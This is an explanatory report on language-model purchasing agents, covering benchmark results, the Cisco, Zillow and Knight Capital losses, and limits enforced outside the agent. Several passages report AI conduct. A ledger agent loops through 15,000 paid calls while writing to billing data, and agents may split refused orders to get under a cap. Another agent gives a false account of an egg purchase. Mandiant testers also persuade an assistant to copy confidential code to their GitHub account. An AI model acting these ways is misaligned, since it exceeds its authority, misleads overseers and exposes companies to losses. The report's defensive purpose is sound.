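The right amount of spare stock depends on the cost of keeping it and the loss from running out. If selling a unit earns $1 and keeping it costs $1 a period, a buyer with immediate delivery and stable demand should have stock left over in half of all periods. If selling it earns $19, the share should be 95%. Using Gemini as the model, Baek and colleagues compared how often each arrangement ended a period with excess stock.

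| Arrangement | Unit earns $1 | Unit earns $4 | Unit earns $19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Model forecasts | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Model revises | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Slow or missing deliveries prevent any method from reaching the ideal shares, so the changes between columns are more informative than the shares themselves. The formula held extra stock clearly more often when running out was expensive. Gemini on its own hardly changed its behaviour, although it was given both costs. The costs had less effect on the final order when Gemini had more control over it.

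This habit does little harm when stock is cheap to keep. With stable demand and a four-period delay, Gemini alone scored 0.842 when the profit was $19 a unit, close to the formula's 0.876. The scores of 0.015 and 0.519 come from the same kind of problem with a profit of $1 a unit. A company that tests an agent on goods that are cheap to keep, such as tinned food, could easily miss a fault that would be expensive with perishable goods, such as fresh fish.

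Overstocking varied by model. Working alone, Grok 4.1 Fast held excess stock in 75% to 83% of periods, while GPT-5 Mini did so in 54% to 58%. All three models responded less to the costs than the formula did.

In AIM-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that several older models also adjusted too little to costs, but stayed close to average demand instead of holding too much. They asked the models to stock a product for one selling period, after which leftovers are worthless. For a product with a high profit margin, the best order is above average demand. Zhao and colleagues used an anchoring factor α to measure how much of the distance to the best order a model fails to cover:

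order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

Suppose average demand is 100 and the best order is 140. GPT-4o had an α of about 1, so it would order roughly 100. GPT-4.1 had an α of 0.405 and would order 124. DeepSeek-V3 had an α of 1.375 and would order 85, adjusting from the average in the wrong direction. Instructions to reflect before answering reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's α from 0.70 to about 0.26, which would raise its order from 112 to about 130. For a low-margin product, the best order is below average demand, so a buyer who stays near the average orders too much.

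Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found that language models made such mistakes even when they had the formula for the best order. The models in that study also chased recent demand more than people do, while Zhao and colleagues found that models chased it less. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, and the wording of the task may matter a great deal.

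Extra stock doesn't always prevent shortages. In another AIM-Bench test, with uncertain demand and delivery times, Qwen-2.5-72B held an average of 6.8 times one period's demand in stock and still ran out in 26% of periods. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 times one period's demand and ran out in 25%. GPT-4.1's total cost was about half of Qwen's, a difference that a manager who tracked only shortages would have missed.

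### People who read the model's reasoning

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each was assigned three ordering problems based on H&M products, with the work divided differently in each. Not everyone finished, so the experiment produced 187 results.

| Who decided the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
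| Model, with the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

People who decided every order after reading the model's reasoning scored highest. When people could only send guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, slightly below the model's score alone. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages, so it doesn't show that the guidance lowered the score. The advantage of deciding every order over giving occasional guidance is much clearer.

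Average scores could rise only because weak players copied the model while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues checked this by comparing the distribution of scores with and without the model's advice. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less if each received the better of their own result and the model's, but only 20% score that low when they work with the model. Then at least 60% must do better working with the model than they or the model would alone. The estimated minimum share of people who did better this way was 60%, 30% and 36% on the three problems, with wide margins of error.

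Participants often changed the model's order just after a jump in demand. For blazers, in summer they ordered less than the model recommended, and towards autumn they ordered more. A quarter of trouser orders never arrived, and people kept ordering more than the model recommended because it didn't always detect the losses. One participant advised it to "ignore the in-transit inventory". According to Baek and colleagues, people added value through the same kind of reasoning as the model, but they made different mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the AI buyer and approver in Anthropic's shop, shared the same underlying model and often made the same mistakes.

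The experiment supports having a person decide from the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show how well this works in a purchasing department. Participants were volunteers in a class whose grades didn't depend on the results, and they managed one product at a time. A buyer responsible for thousands of products would have to choose which orders to review this closely. On one of the three problems, the person and model together scored slightly below the better of the two alone, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. Baek and colleagues say that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change the ranking.

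### Newer models and a method without one

InventoryBench has a public leaderboard that accepts new methods. In September, *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten public results, which were still those from February, with the same three models. The closest evidence for newer models comes from a different test.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four models on managing orders for an electronics importer over 26 weeks, in 50 scenarios. The models had to recognise hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a change in demand, from noisy weekly figures. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named between 84% and 88% of these problems, usually in the week the problem began.

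Models that noticed a problem often still placed poor orders. Deb and Krishnan scored them on a scale where 0 is the result of a fixed order-up-to rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 is the result of a statistical method that uses the same figures as the models plus knowledge of how the simulated world works. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so a company would have paid less with the fixed rule than with either of those two.

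In one scenario, a canal closed for two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified the closure, then ordered 80 units when customers wanted about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. It also paid for air freight and locked in its shipping rate for four weeks. The canal reopened in week 5, but the company still bore the cost of the extra stock. A better detector of changes would not have helped here, because the agent had already recognised the disruption when it bought too much.

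Deb and Krishnan didn't measure false alarms in calm weeks, so STOCKTAKE doesn't show whether newer models still detect changes that aren't there. It also doesn't directly test whether a model can tell a temporary spike from a lasting shift. A four-week promotion and a longer seasonal rise both begin with the same surge in the figures, and a model gets credit for identifying demand as the problem even if it doesn't say how long the surge will last.

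The best result on InventoryBench now comes from SabreAgent, a system built by Liu, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It makes no calls to a language model while ordering. Instead, it combines several simple forecasts, gives more weight to those that have recently done well, and calculates each order from simulated demand. It scored 0.631, compared with 0.538 for the best public entry. A language model sketched a seasonal curve for each product and proposed ordering rules in advance, but the system scored 0.618 without those parts. The comparison slightly favours SabreAgent because its designers had seen some of the test results while developing it.

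Liu and colleagues also calculated the score for a single fixed stock target, using the best target for each problem, chosen after seeing all the demand. No company could use this method, since nobody knows the best target in advance. It scored 0.589, more than any of the ten public entries, even though it never reacted to a change. Its advantage was largest with a four-period delivery delay, but most of the entries beat it when delivery was immediate.

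Finally, Liu and colleagues let a language model adjust SabreAgent's orders each period, within limits, on 124 of the problems. For H&M products, the score fell by 0.030 with a four-period delay and rose by 0.010 with random deliveries. The other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. A company with reliable but slow suppliers may therefore do better to use the model's knowledge of seasons in the forecast rather than let it adjust weekly order quantities.

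## Two large losses before language-model agents: Cisco in 2001 and Zillow in 2021

InventoryBench puts no real money at risk, and Andon Labs gave Luna and Mona budgets of $100,000 or less. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a language-model agent that committed millions of dollars because it misread demand.

Lawyers are already preparing for AI agents to cause similar losses. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* describes an agent that misreads duplicated or faulty demand data and places too many purchase orders, leaving a manufacturer with write-downs and disputes over cancellation. The article presents this as a possible future case and names no company that it has happened to.

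The documented mistakes by language-model agents are much smaller. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose agent added 72 eggs to a grocery order, a mistake that didn't involve misreading demand. The agent first suggested that it had misread his shopping list, but the list didn't mention eggs, and the agent could find no note explaining the purchase.

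Larger losses may have gone unreported. A company that writes off surplus stock doesn't have to say which program ordered it, and it may prefer to blame the market. For now, the evidence of large losses comes from older systems, in which software and managers shared the decision. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of parts and purchase commitments in 2001. Zillow, a property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses in 2021.

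### Why Cisco's order book grew faster than its customers' needs

Cisco sells routers and switches, which direct traffic across computer networks. Its sales grew by 55% in the year to July 2000, and then parts ran short. By October, Cisco had a $3.8 billion backlog of customer orders, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. Its chief executive, John Chambers, recalled in eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001) that in late 2000 the company was telling customers delivery would take 26 weeks.

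Long waits make customers order more even if they aren't installing equipment any faster. Suppose a phone company installs ten routers a week and normally waits four weeks for delivery, so it keeps 40 on order. If the wait grows to 26 weeks, it has to keep 260 on order to maintain that pace, and Cisco receives orders for 220 extra routers.

Duplicate orders multiply the effect. Frustrated customers and resellers began to order from several distributors at once, according to MH&L News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. ICMR's *Cisco Systems*, a teaching case, adds that many customers also ordered similar equipment from Cisco's competitors, much as computer makers had done with memory chips in the 1980s. If the phone company orders its 260 routers from each of three Cisco distributors, Cisco sees orders for 780. When the wait returns to four weeks and the company goes back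 to one distributor, it needs only 40 on order. Orders for the other 740 disappear, although the company has installed ten routers a week throughout.

Demand was also overstated among Cisco's suppliers. Contract manufacturers built most of Cisco's products, and several might compete for the same job. ICMR gives the example of three manufacturers bidding to build 10,000 routers, which would look to chipmakers like demand for 30,000. This made the parts shortage look worse than it was and gave Cisco another reason to buy early.

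### From purchase commitments to the write-off

Cisco's managers kept adding stock and capacity because demand had exceeded their expectations through most of 2000, finance chief Larry Carter said in a news release (Cisco, 2001). According to ICMR, the company ordered large quantities of scarce components based on its sales force's projections and made long-term commitments to manufacturers and component makers.

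Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001), its report for the quarter that ended on 27 January, shows a build-up of parts and other raw materials from $145 million to $941 million in six months, while finished goods grew only from $496 million to $610 million. Cisco also financed the stock of some suppliers, and the amount it recorded for this rose from $25 million to $645 million. It had accepted longer purchase commitments to keep delivery times down.

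| Quarter ending | Sales | Cisco's stock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $5.7 billion | $1.23 billion |
| October 2000 | $6.5 billion | about $1.96 billion |
| January 2001 | $6.7 billion | $2.53 billion |
| April 2001 | $4.7 billion | about $1.6 billion expected, after the write-off |
| July 2001 | $4.3 billion | $1.68 billion |

In November 2000, Cisco raised its forecast of sales growth for the financial year to between 50% and 60%, when its inventory had already grown by more than half since July, according to InternetNews' *Investors Must Believe Their Own Eyes*. CIOL's *Cisco Q2 earnings sales miss expectations* reports that customers' spending slowed sharply in mid-December. In its report for the January quarter, Cisco acknowledged that it held more inventory than its current sales forecasts called for. It had lowered those forecasts by then, but it already owned the parts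 and had committed to buying more.

On 16 April 2001, Cisco announced that it expected a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. The final charge was $2.249 billion. It covered purchase commitments as well as goods in stock, and Cisco didn't publish the split. Deducting the whole amount from January's stock of $2.53 billion would have left less than $0.3 billion, but Cisco expected to hold about $1.6 billion after the charge. New deliveries during the quarter could explain part of the difference. Still, a good share of the charge probably covered goods that Cisco had agreed to buy but not yet received.

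By late July, Cisco had used $572 million of the amount it had set aside, according to its annual report (Cisco, 2001). That included $329 million to settle purchase commitments. Cisco settled these for $129 million less than expected, so it apparently paid about $200 million to get out of them. The $129 million saving made up most of a $187 million benefit that Cisco recorded in the July quarter. The benefit reduced the cost to about $2.06 billion, although CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) reported it as a further charge.

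### How much of the demand was real

Cisco attributed the charge to a sudden and significant fall in demand and didn't blame duplicate orders in its annual report. But according to research at Stanford's business school cited by MH&L News, Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if management had recognised the duplicate orders and adjusted its sales forecast.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the duplicates, but the sales figures suggest that they were only part of the problem. When a customer cancels a duplicate order before delivery, Cisco loses an order from its backlog, not a sale. Yet its quarterly sales fell by 36% between January and July 2001, so customers must have been buying less equipment as well as cancelling orders. (Distributors could return some of their stock, so even the sales figures may have overstated what users wanted in 2000.)

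Cisco's sales in the quarter to July 2001 were almost the same as the $4.36 billion in the quarter to January 2000. In hindsight, the growth of 2000 was a temporary spike, but it lasted about a year, which is long enough to pass most statistical tests a purchasing department would apply. The duplicate orders made the spike look larger, and the parts shortage pushed Cisco to sign commitments before it could tell whether the demand would last.

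### Was the forecasting software to blame?

Cisco was famous for its information systems, so many people blamed them for the loss. The journalist Scott Berinato, writing in *CIO* magazine, blamed the systems partly because the software couldn't distinguish real demand from forecasts that sales staff had inflated to protect themselves against shortages (summarised in Boasson, 2005, *The Telecommunication Industry*). ICMR reports that analysts thought Cisco's systems never modelled what would happen if growth stopped.

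Software that adds up orders without checking which come from the same customer will count the same need several times, and will do so faster than a clerk. Cisco was proud of its "virtual close", which let it complete its accounts within hours, but that system reported past results and didn't predict what customers would want in six months. If a third of the orders are duplicates, totalling them hourly instead of monthly doesn't make the total more accurate.

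The evidence is weak for the more specific accusation that Cisco's sales staff and partners sometimes booked one order three times without the system detecting it. The Register (2001) repeated the claim but called the evidence hearsay. The claim came from a Dell executive who boasted that Dell had no such problems.

DQ India's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, a reprint of a 2001 BusinessWeek article by Pete Engardio, argues that sales managers and chief executives still made the forecasts, however automated the rest of the supply chain had become. Its main example is Solectron, a contract manufacturer that supplied Cisco and its rivals. In the autumn of 2000, Solectron's managers could see that their customers couldn't all win the sales they forecast. The big equipment makers told Solectron and other contractors to produce as much as they could anyway, and promised to pay for surplus materials.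 When the equipment makers finally cut production, Solectron couldn't stop orders to all of its 4,000 suppliers in time and was left with $4.7 billion of inventory.

A promise to pay for a supplier's surplus is a commitment, even if the buyer never issues a purchase order for the goods. A spending limit that counted only Cisco's own purchase orders would have excluded that promise and the $645 million of inventory financing.

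Other suppliers had doubts too. DQ India's *The Lords of Tech What Were They Thinking?* reports that one told BusinessWeek it had known Cisco's order rate was already falling while Cisco was still optimistic. Boasson found that such doubts had little effect, likely because Cisco's outsourcing arrangements gave suppliers little stake in its success and so little incentive to disagree with its forecasts.

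Chambers told eWeek that no system could have protected Cisco from the sudden fall in orders and the cancellations. That seems too generous to his own company. No system could have predicted the date, but anyone could have calculated Cisco's risk on paper without it. In January 2001, its inventory would have lasted about 13 weeks at the current rate of sales. If sales fell by 30%, as they did the following quarter, it would last about 18 weeks, not counting goods on order. The software had faults, but managers chose to trust the order book, raise the forecast and sign the long commitments.

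Cisco responded with more automation. In late 2000 it had begun work on eHub, a system to connect it with contract manufacturers and component suppliers. ICMR describes a rule that eHub could apply to purchase orders, under which an order would lapse unless the supplier's software confirmed receipt within two hours and accepted it within 24. eHub would also send everyone one cumulative forecast, so that chipmakers would stop counting the same routers three times. But it would not have revealed that one customer had ordered from three distributors. The project also ran late, connecting 60 companies by the end of 2001 instead of the planned 250.

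### Which limit would have stopped Cisco early

A ceiling on total exposure would have done little to limit Cisco's purchases if it had been based on what the company could afford. In January 2001, Cisco had about $3.2 billion in inventory and supplier financing, compared with nearly $18 billion in cash and investments. A ceiling of $2 billion would have held back purchases in autumn 2000. But a company growing 50% a year has to keep raising any fixed ceiling, and the managers who raised the sales forecast in November would probably have raised the ceiling too.

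Cisco could also have held for review any purchase justified only by recent data. This rule works well when the risk is mistaking a busy week for a trend, but Cisco's annual sales had tripled between 1997 and 2000. A reviewer who asked for a full year of evidence would have received it and approved the order. The rule would have helped only if it also required evidence other than customer orders, such as how much equipment customers had installed or whether they could pay for more. Many of the new telephone and internet companies that bought from Cisco were deep in debt.

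The limit most likely to have worked is one on how fast commitments could grow relative to a baseline. Cisco already had a suitable baseline in its goal of turning over its stock seven to eight times a year. Turnover was 7.8 in the July 2000 quarter and 4.6 in the January 2001 quarter. The same calculation for the October quarter gives about 6.0, already well below the goal. Between July and October, stock rose by 59% and sales by 14%. An approval threshold tied to the goal would therefore have sent large component orders to a senior manager before Cisco raised its forecast, and about six weeks before customers' spending slowed.

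To meet a goal of seven inventory turns in the October quarter, Cisco would have had to end it with about $470 million less stock. Its cost of sales was about 37% of revenue. If demand had kept growing, every missing dollar of parts had blocked a sale, and no customer had been willing to wait, Cisco would have lost nearly $1.3 billion in sales and about $800 million in gross profit. The loss would probably have been smaller, because some of the parts were sitting unused and many customers were already waiting half a year. But it could also have been larger, since one missing chip can hold up a whole router.

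These margins help explain why Cisco took the risk. By the same rule as for the café's pastries, an extra dollar of parts was worth buying if the chance of using it was above about 37%. Cisco overestimated that chance because it relied on an order book that its own delivery delays had inflated.

A limit based on stock would have prevented only part of the loss, because by October Cisco had committed to buy goods that had not yet arrived.

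### Zillow's offers for houses

Zillow's mistake was about prices more than quantities. The company was best known for its property listings and for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying homes itself through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid cash, made light repairs and tried to resell each home within a few months. (The Zillow figures below are approximate, and anyone who needs to rely on them should check them against the company's filings for the third quarter of 2021.)

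A company in this business sets its offer by estimating what the home will sell for after repairs, then subtracting its costs and the profit it wants. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today, and the model forecasts that prices will rise 6% before the resale, to $424,000. Repairs, financing and selling costs come to $25,000, and the company wants to earn $5,000, so it can offer $394,000. If prices stay flat, the company sells for $400,000 and loses $19,000. The growth forecast adds $24,000 to the offer, much as a trend term adds units to an inventory order.

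Sellers make the errors more expensive because they can refuse offers they think are too low and quickly accept those they think are too high. Even if a model's estimates are right on average, a company using it will therefore tend to buy the homes it has overvalued.

US house prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021. In February, Zillow began to present the Zestimate as an opening cash offer for some homes. It bought about 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,700 in the third, when it sold only about 3,000. Price growth then slowed. In mid-October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, and on 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the homes it owned by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 a home. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had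 agreed to buy but did not yet own.

As with Cisco, a large part of the loss came from commitments to buy. At the end of September, Zillow owned nearly 10,000 homes and had contracts to buy about 8,000 more. It could stop making offers in a day, but it couldn't simply drop those contracts.

### Model error, buying targets or slow renovations

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which had proved much less predictable than the company expected. His explanation fits the write-down, but the slowing market can't be the only cause, because a rival, Opendoor, bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and took no write-down on that scale.

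If the model was the main problem, the most useful limit would have been a hold on purchases justified only by recent data. In the example, Zillow would calculate a second offer of $370,000, which assumes no further price growth. Any offer above that would need a person's approval, or at least count against a separate, smaller budget. The rule would have started to apply in the spring, well before the third-quarter purchases. But in a rising market, few owners would accept $370,000 if a competitor offered $394,000, so Zillow might have bought hardly any homes for months.

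Others blame management's targets. Zillow had told investors in 2019 that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month within three to five years, and it was well behind Opendoor. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had responded to unexpectedly high resale profits in the spring by adding to the model's prices, and had limited the power of Zillow's own pricing specialists to lower them. If that is right, human reviewers still took part but had less power to make the most important correction, which was to lower the prices. Calling the loss an algorithm's mistake would also be misleading, since people had chosen to pay more than the algorithm recommended.

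A hold on purchases would not have helped much if the same managers who had targets to meet could lift it. A cap on growth would have been harder to dispute, provided that somebody outside the home-buying business controlled it. Suppose Zillow could buy no more than 1.5 homes for each one it sold. In the third quarter it would have bought about 4,500 homes instead of 9,700. At an average loss of $31,000 per home, buying 5,200 fewer would have saved about $160 million. If prices had kept rising and each of those homes had earned $10,000, the cap would have cost Zillow $52 million.

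The third explanation is renovation capacity. When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it cited a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers, and didn't mention prices. The backlog can't by itself explain why Zillow paid too much, but it made each overpayment riskier. A home that waits three extra months for a new kitchen costs more to finance, and the company has to predict prices three months further ahead. The same cap on growth would have helped here, because homes waiting for repairs can't be sold, and under the cap fewer sales would have meant fewer purchases.

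A ceiling on total exposure would have helped against all three causes, but it would have taken effect later. If Zillow had set the ceiling at 10,000 homes and counted only those it owned, it would not have reached the ceiling by the end of September. If the ceiling had also covered homes under contract, Zillow would have had to stop signing contracts some weeks earlier and would have had up to 8,000 fewer homes to resell. If the market had kept rising, those homes would have earned about $80 million, at the same $10,000 each.

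## Limits enforced outside the program that decides: Knight Capital and signed payment mandates

Cisco and Zillow kept buying for months, so their managers had time to change course. Software that places thousands of orders a minute can spend the money before anyone works out what is wrong. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. Knight had not misread demand, but one of its programs could no longer count what it had already bought and sold, and the firm had not connected its account limit to anything that could stop an order.

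### How Knight's software lost count

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure. Knight accepted the resulting settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old SMARS feature, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

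In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to update one. Nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

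At Knight, 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let most of them through.

Knight's staff missed an early warning and then made the problem worse. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, engineers tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

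### A $2 million limit that stopped nothing

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If they accumulated at an even pace, the account passed its limit within the first second. But the limit was not linked to SMARS, so the orders continued.

Senior staff could see the account growing on Knight's monitoring tool. It showed trades only after they happened, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had a loss-triggered one for some strategies.

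The SEC had already made such stops compulsory. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to block any order that would exceed them. Brokers must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size is clearly wrong, including when the problem shows only across several orders in a short period. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't raise or switch off its own limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

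Companies that buy heaters or napkins aren't subject to Rule 15c3-5, but they can copy its design. The agent takes the role of the broker's customer, who can propose orders but has no control over the limit. The same company can run both the agent and the program that enforces the limit, since the separation missing at Knight was between two of its own programs.

A second technician might well have caught the missed server in a few minutes and prevented the whole loss, but such a check protects against only one cause. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to generate real prices. It responded by changing the controls on that system and adding an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider more broadly whether it could block mistaken orders whatever their cause. An automatic stop on the firm's total position would have limited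 the damage from a fault that nobody at Knight had thought of.

Automatic stops sometimes block good orders. A ten-minute pause may cause a stockbroker's customers to miss the price they wanted, but it hardly matters to a company that waits six weeks for its heaters. Hard stops are therefore easier to justify in purchasing than in share trading, except for goods with a daily deadline, such as a café's bread.

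### The ledger agent's $50,000 hour

A language-model agent can get stuck in a loop as well. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in less than an hour. The requests cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's live transactions. The case comes from *AI Risk and Resilience*, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant.

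Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a more detailed secondhand account. The agent was resolving discrepancies in a large financial company's ledger when it reached a corrupted entry. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Nobody had attacked the system. The agent could also write directly to the billing databases, so its loop disrupted real transactions.

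The average request cost about $3.30, so a sensible cap on the cost of a single request would not have stopped the agent. But at its average pace of more than 250 requests a minute, a cap of 200 requests an hour would have stopped it in less than a minute, after it had spent about $670. A report that arrives on Monday comes too late when an agent can spend the money in an hour. Churchill argues that software should check the number of requests against a limit before each paid action.

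Some budgets only report spending and don't limit it. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant whose account ran up the bill overnight after an outsider found a forgotten access key and sent more than 60,000 requests. No agent was at fault, but an agent in a loop could have run up a similar bill, because the budget didn't stop the spending.

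InfoQ (2026) draws the same distinction in its advice on giving agents access to cloud services. Budget-based controls take effect at the time of the invoice, while alerts on particular events and blocks on permissions take effect when the agent acts. A block stops the agent by itself, but an alert needs somebody to read it and respond. Knight's staff did not act on the 97 emails they received.

### Which limit stops which mistake

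A purchasing agent needs several limits because each one misses some bad orders. Suppose an Indian retailer sets the following limits for an agent that restocks its shops.

| Limit | Example | A mistake it stops | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | 50,000 rupees | One order for 500,000 rupees | Forty orders of 50,000 rupees each |
| Cumulative | 500,000 rupees a month, counting unpaid orders | The same forty orders, after the tenth | 500,000 rupees spent on goods nobody wants |
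| Rate | 5 orders a day | A loop that places hundreds of orders an hour | One needless order every Monday |
| Per supplier | 150,000 rupees a month | A long run of orders to one fraudulent supplier | The same goods ordered from three suppliers |
| Per item | 5 weeks of cover | Fifty weeks' supply of toilet covers | Six candles in each of twenty scents |
| Expiry of authority | End of the month | Orders from an agent that everyone has forgotten | Anything that goes wrong before then |

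Each of the forty orders is within the 50,000-rupee cap, but together they total 2 million rupees. An agent might create such a series by accident. Human buyers sometimes split a large purchase to stay below their signing limit, and an agent whose order for 80,000 rupees is refused might try two orders for 40,000 each. The retailer can catch simple cases by adding up all orders for the same item over a few days before applying the cap.

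Only the cumulative limit caps what the retailer can lose in a month. The rate limit gives people time to notice a problem. An agent in a loop could spend the month's 500,000 rupees in seconds if it had only a cumulative limit, but it would need two days if it could place only five orders a day, each for at most 50,000 rupees.

Both limits can also leave shelves empty. In the weeks before Diwali, the shops may really need eight orders a day. If the agent wastes 400,000 rupees in the first two days of the month, it has only 100,000 left for the rest of the month. Smaller weekly limits would reduce that problem, but they would leave less room for a justified large order.

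The limit on weeks of cover comes closest to controlling misread demand, but it depends on how the company measures normal demand. When the shop that normally sells 100 units a week orders 540 after a single week of 300, its inventory position rises to 640 units, or 6.4 weeks of normal demand. A cap of five weeks would cut the order to 400 and the surplus from 240 units to 100.

But the cap does nothing if the software measures weeks of cover against its own forecast. The busy week has raised the forecast to 160, so 640 units count as exactly four weeks of cover. An order-up-to rule that aims for four weeks of forecast demand will always produce four weeks of cover by that measure, however wrong the forecast is. The cap therefore needs a baseline that changes more slowly, such as median weekly demand over the past six months, which one busy week barely affects.

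A slow baseline causes the opposite problem when the rise is real. If demand stays at 300, the shop needs an inventory position of 1,200, but the cap holds it at 500 until somebody changes the cap. The median would take about three months to catch up.

### Reserving the money before the order goes out

A limit also has to count orders as soon as they are sent. Knight set position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not count orders it had sent that were still waiting to trade. A purchasing budget that leaves out unpaid orders has the same fault.

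Suppose the retailer has committed 420,000 of its 500,000 rupees, and two copies of its agent each prepare an order for 50,000. If the software sends orders first and checks the budget afterwards, both orders go out and the total reaches 520,000. A supplier's software may have accepted both before the check runs.

Checking the budget before sending an order isn't enough if the software records the order only after sending it. Two copies of the software can check at the same moment, both find 80,000 rupees left, and both send an order. Forty copies could do the same, and the retailer would commit another 2 million rupees.

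The way around this is to reserve the money before sending anything. A separate program, which can be quite simple, stands between the agent and the suppliers:

1. **Reserve.** The agent submits a proposed order, and the program adds the amount to the running total.
2. **Check.** If the new total is above the limit, or the order breaks another limit, the program takes the amount off again and refuses the order.
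3. **Send.** Otherwise the program sends the purchase order to the supplier.
4. **Settle or release.** If the supplier accepts, the reserved amount becomes a commitment. If the supplier declines, the program releases the money.

The program must finish the first two steps for one order before it starts the next. In the example, the first order raises the total to 470,000 rupees. The second would raise the total to 520,000, so the program rejects that order. Handling orders one at a time adds a fraction of a second, which makes no practical difference to purchasing.

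The last step is the hardest to get right. If the supplier confirms at 53,000 rupees instead of 50,000, the program has to reserve the extra 3,000 and check again before the company agrees. If the supplier doesn't reply, the program can't safely release the money after an hour, because the supplier may already be packing the goods. Somebody has to withdraw the order or find out what happened. If the program resends an order because the first message seemed to fail, it should use the same order number so the supplier can recognise the duplicate.

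Paying the invoice shouldn't free any room under a monthly limit either. Otherwise an agent whose suppliers are paid quickly could spend the same 500,000 rupees several times in a month.

The company also has to decide what follows a refusal. The ledger agent treated a failed step as a reason to try again, and a purchasing agent might respond to a refused order by proposing another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists "budget and breaker" as one function of the system that governs an agent. A breaker, in this sense, stops the agent altogether. After three refusals in ten minutes, for example, it could suspend all ordering until a person has reviewed the situation. Ordering should also stop if the program that holds the running total breaks down, because otherwise the agent could keep ordering without a limit.

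### A limit in the instructions

Writing a limit into the agent's instructions, as Anthropic did with its shop agent, Claudius, is much easier than enforcing it outside the agent. But the agent then has to remember the limit, add up its own orders correctly and resist anyone who argues for an exception. The agents in Anthropic's shop had trouble with all three.

Persuasion can also get past an agent's permissions. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's testers told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and the assistant copied confidential code to a GitHub account the testers controlled. The company had approved GitHub, a site for sharing software, as a destination, so nothing blocked the transfer. A list of approved suppliers has a similar weakness if it includes a marketplace where anyone can sell.

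It is still useful to tell the agent its budget, although the company shouldn't rely on the agent to obey it. An agent that has been told its budget can plan within it, which may be partly why a hard budget lowered costs in the Beer Game. Without that instruction, the agent may waste time on orders that the program will refuse.

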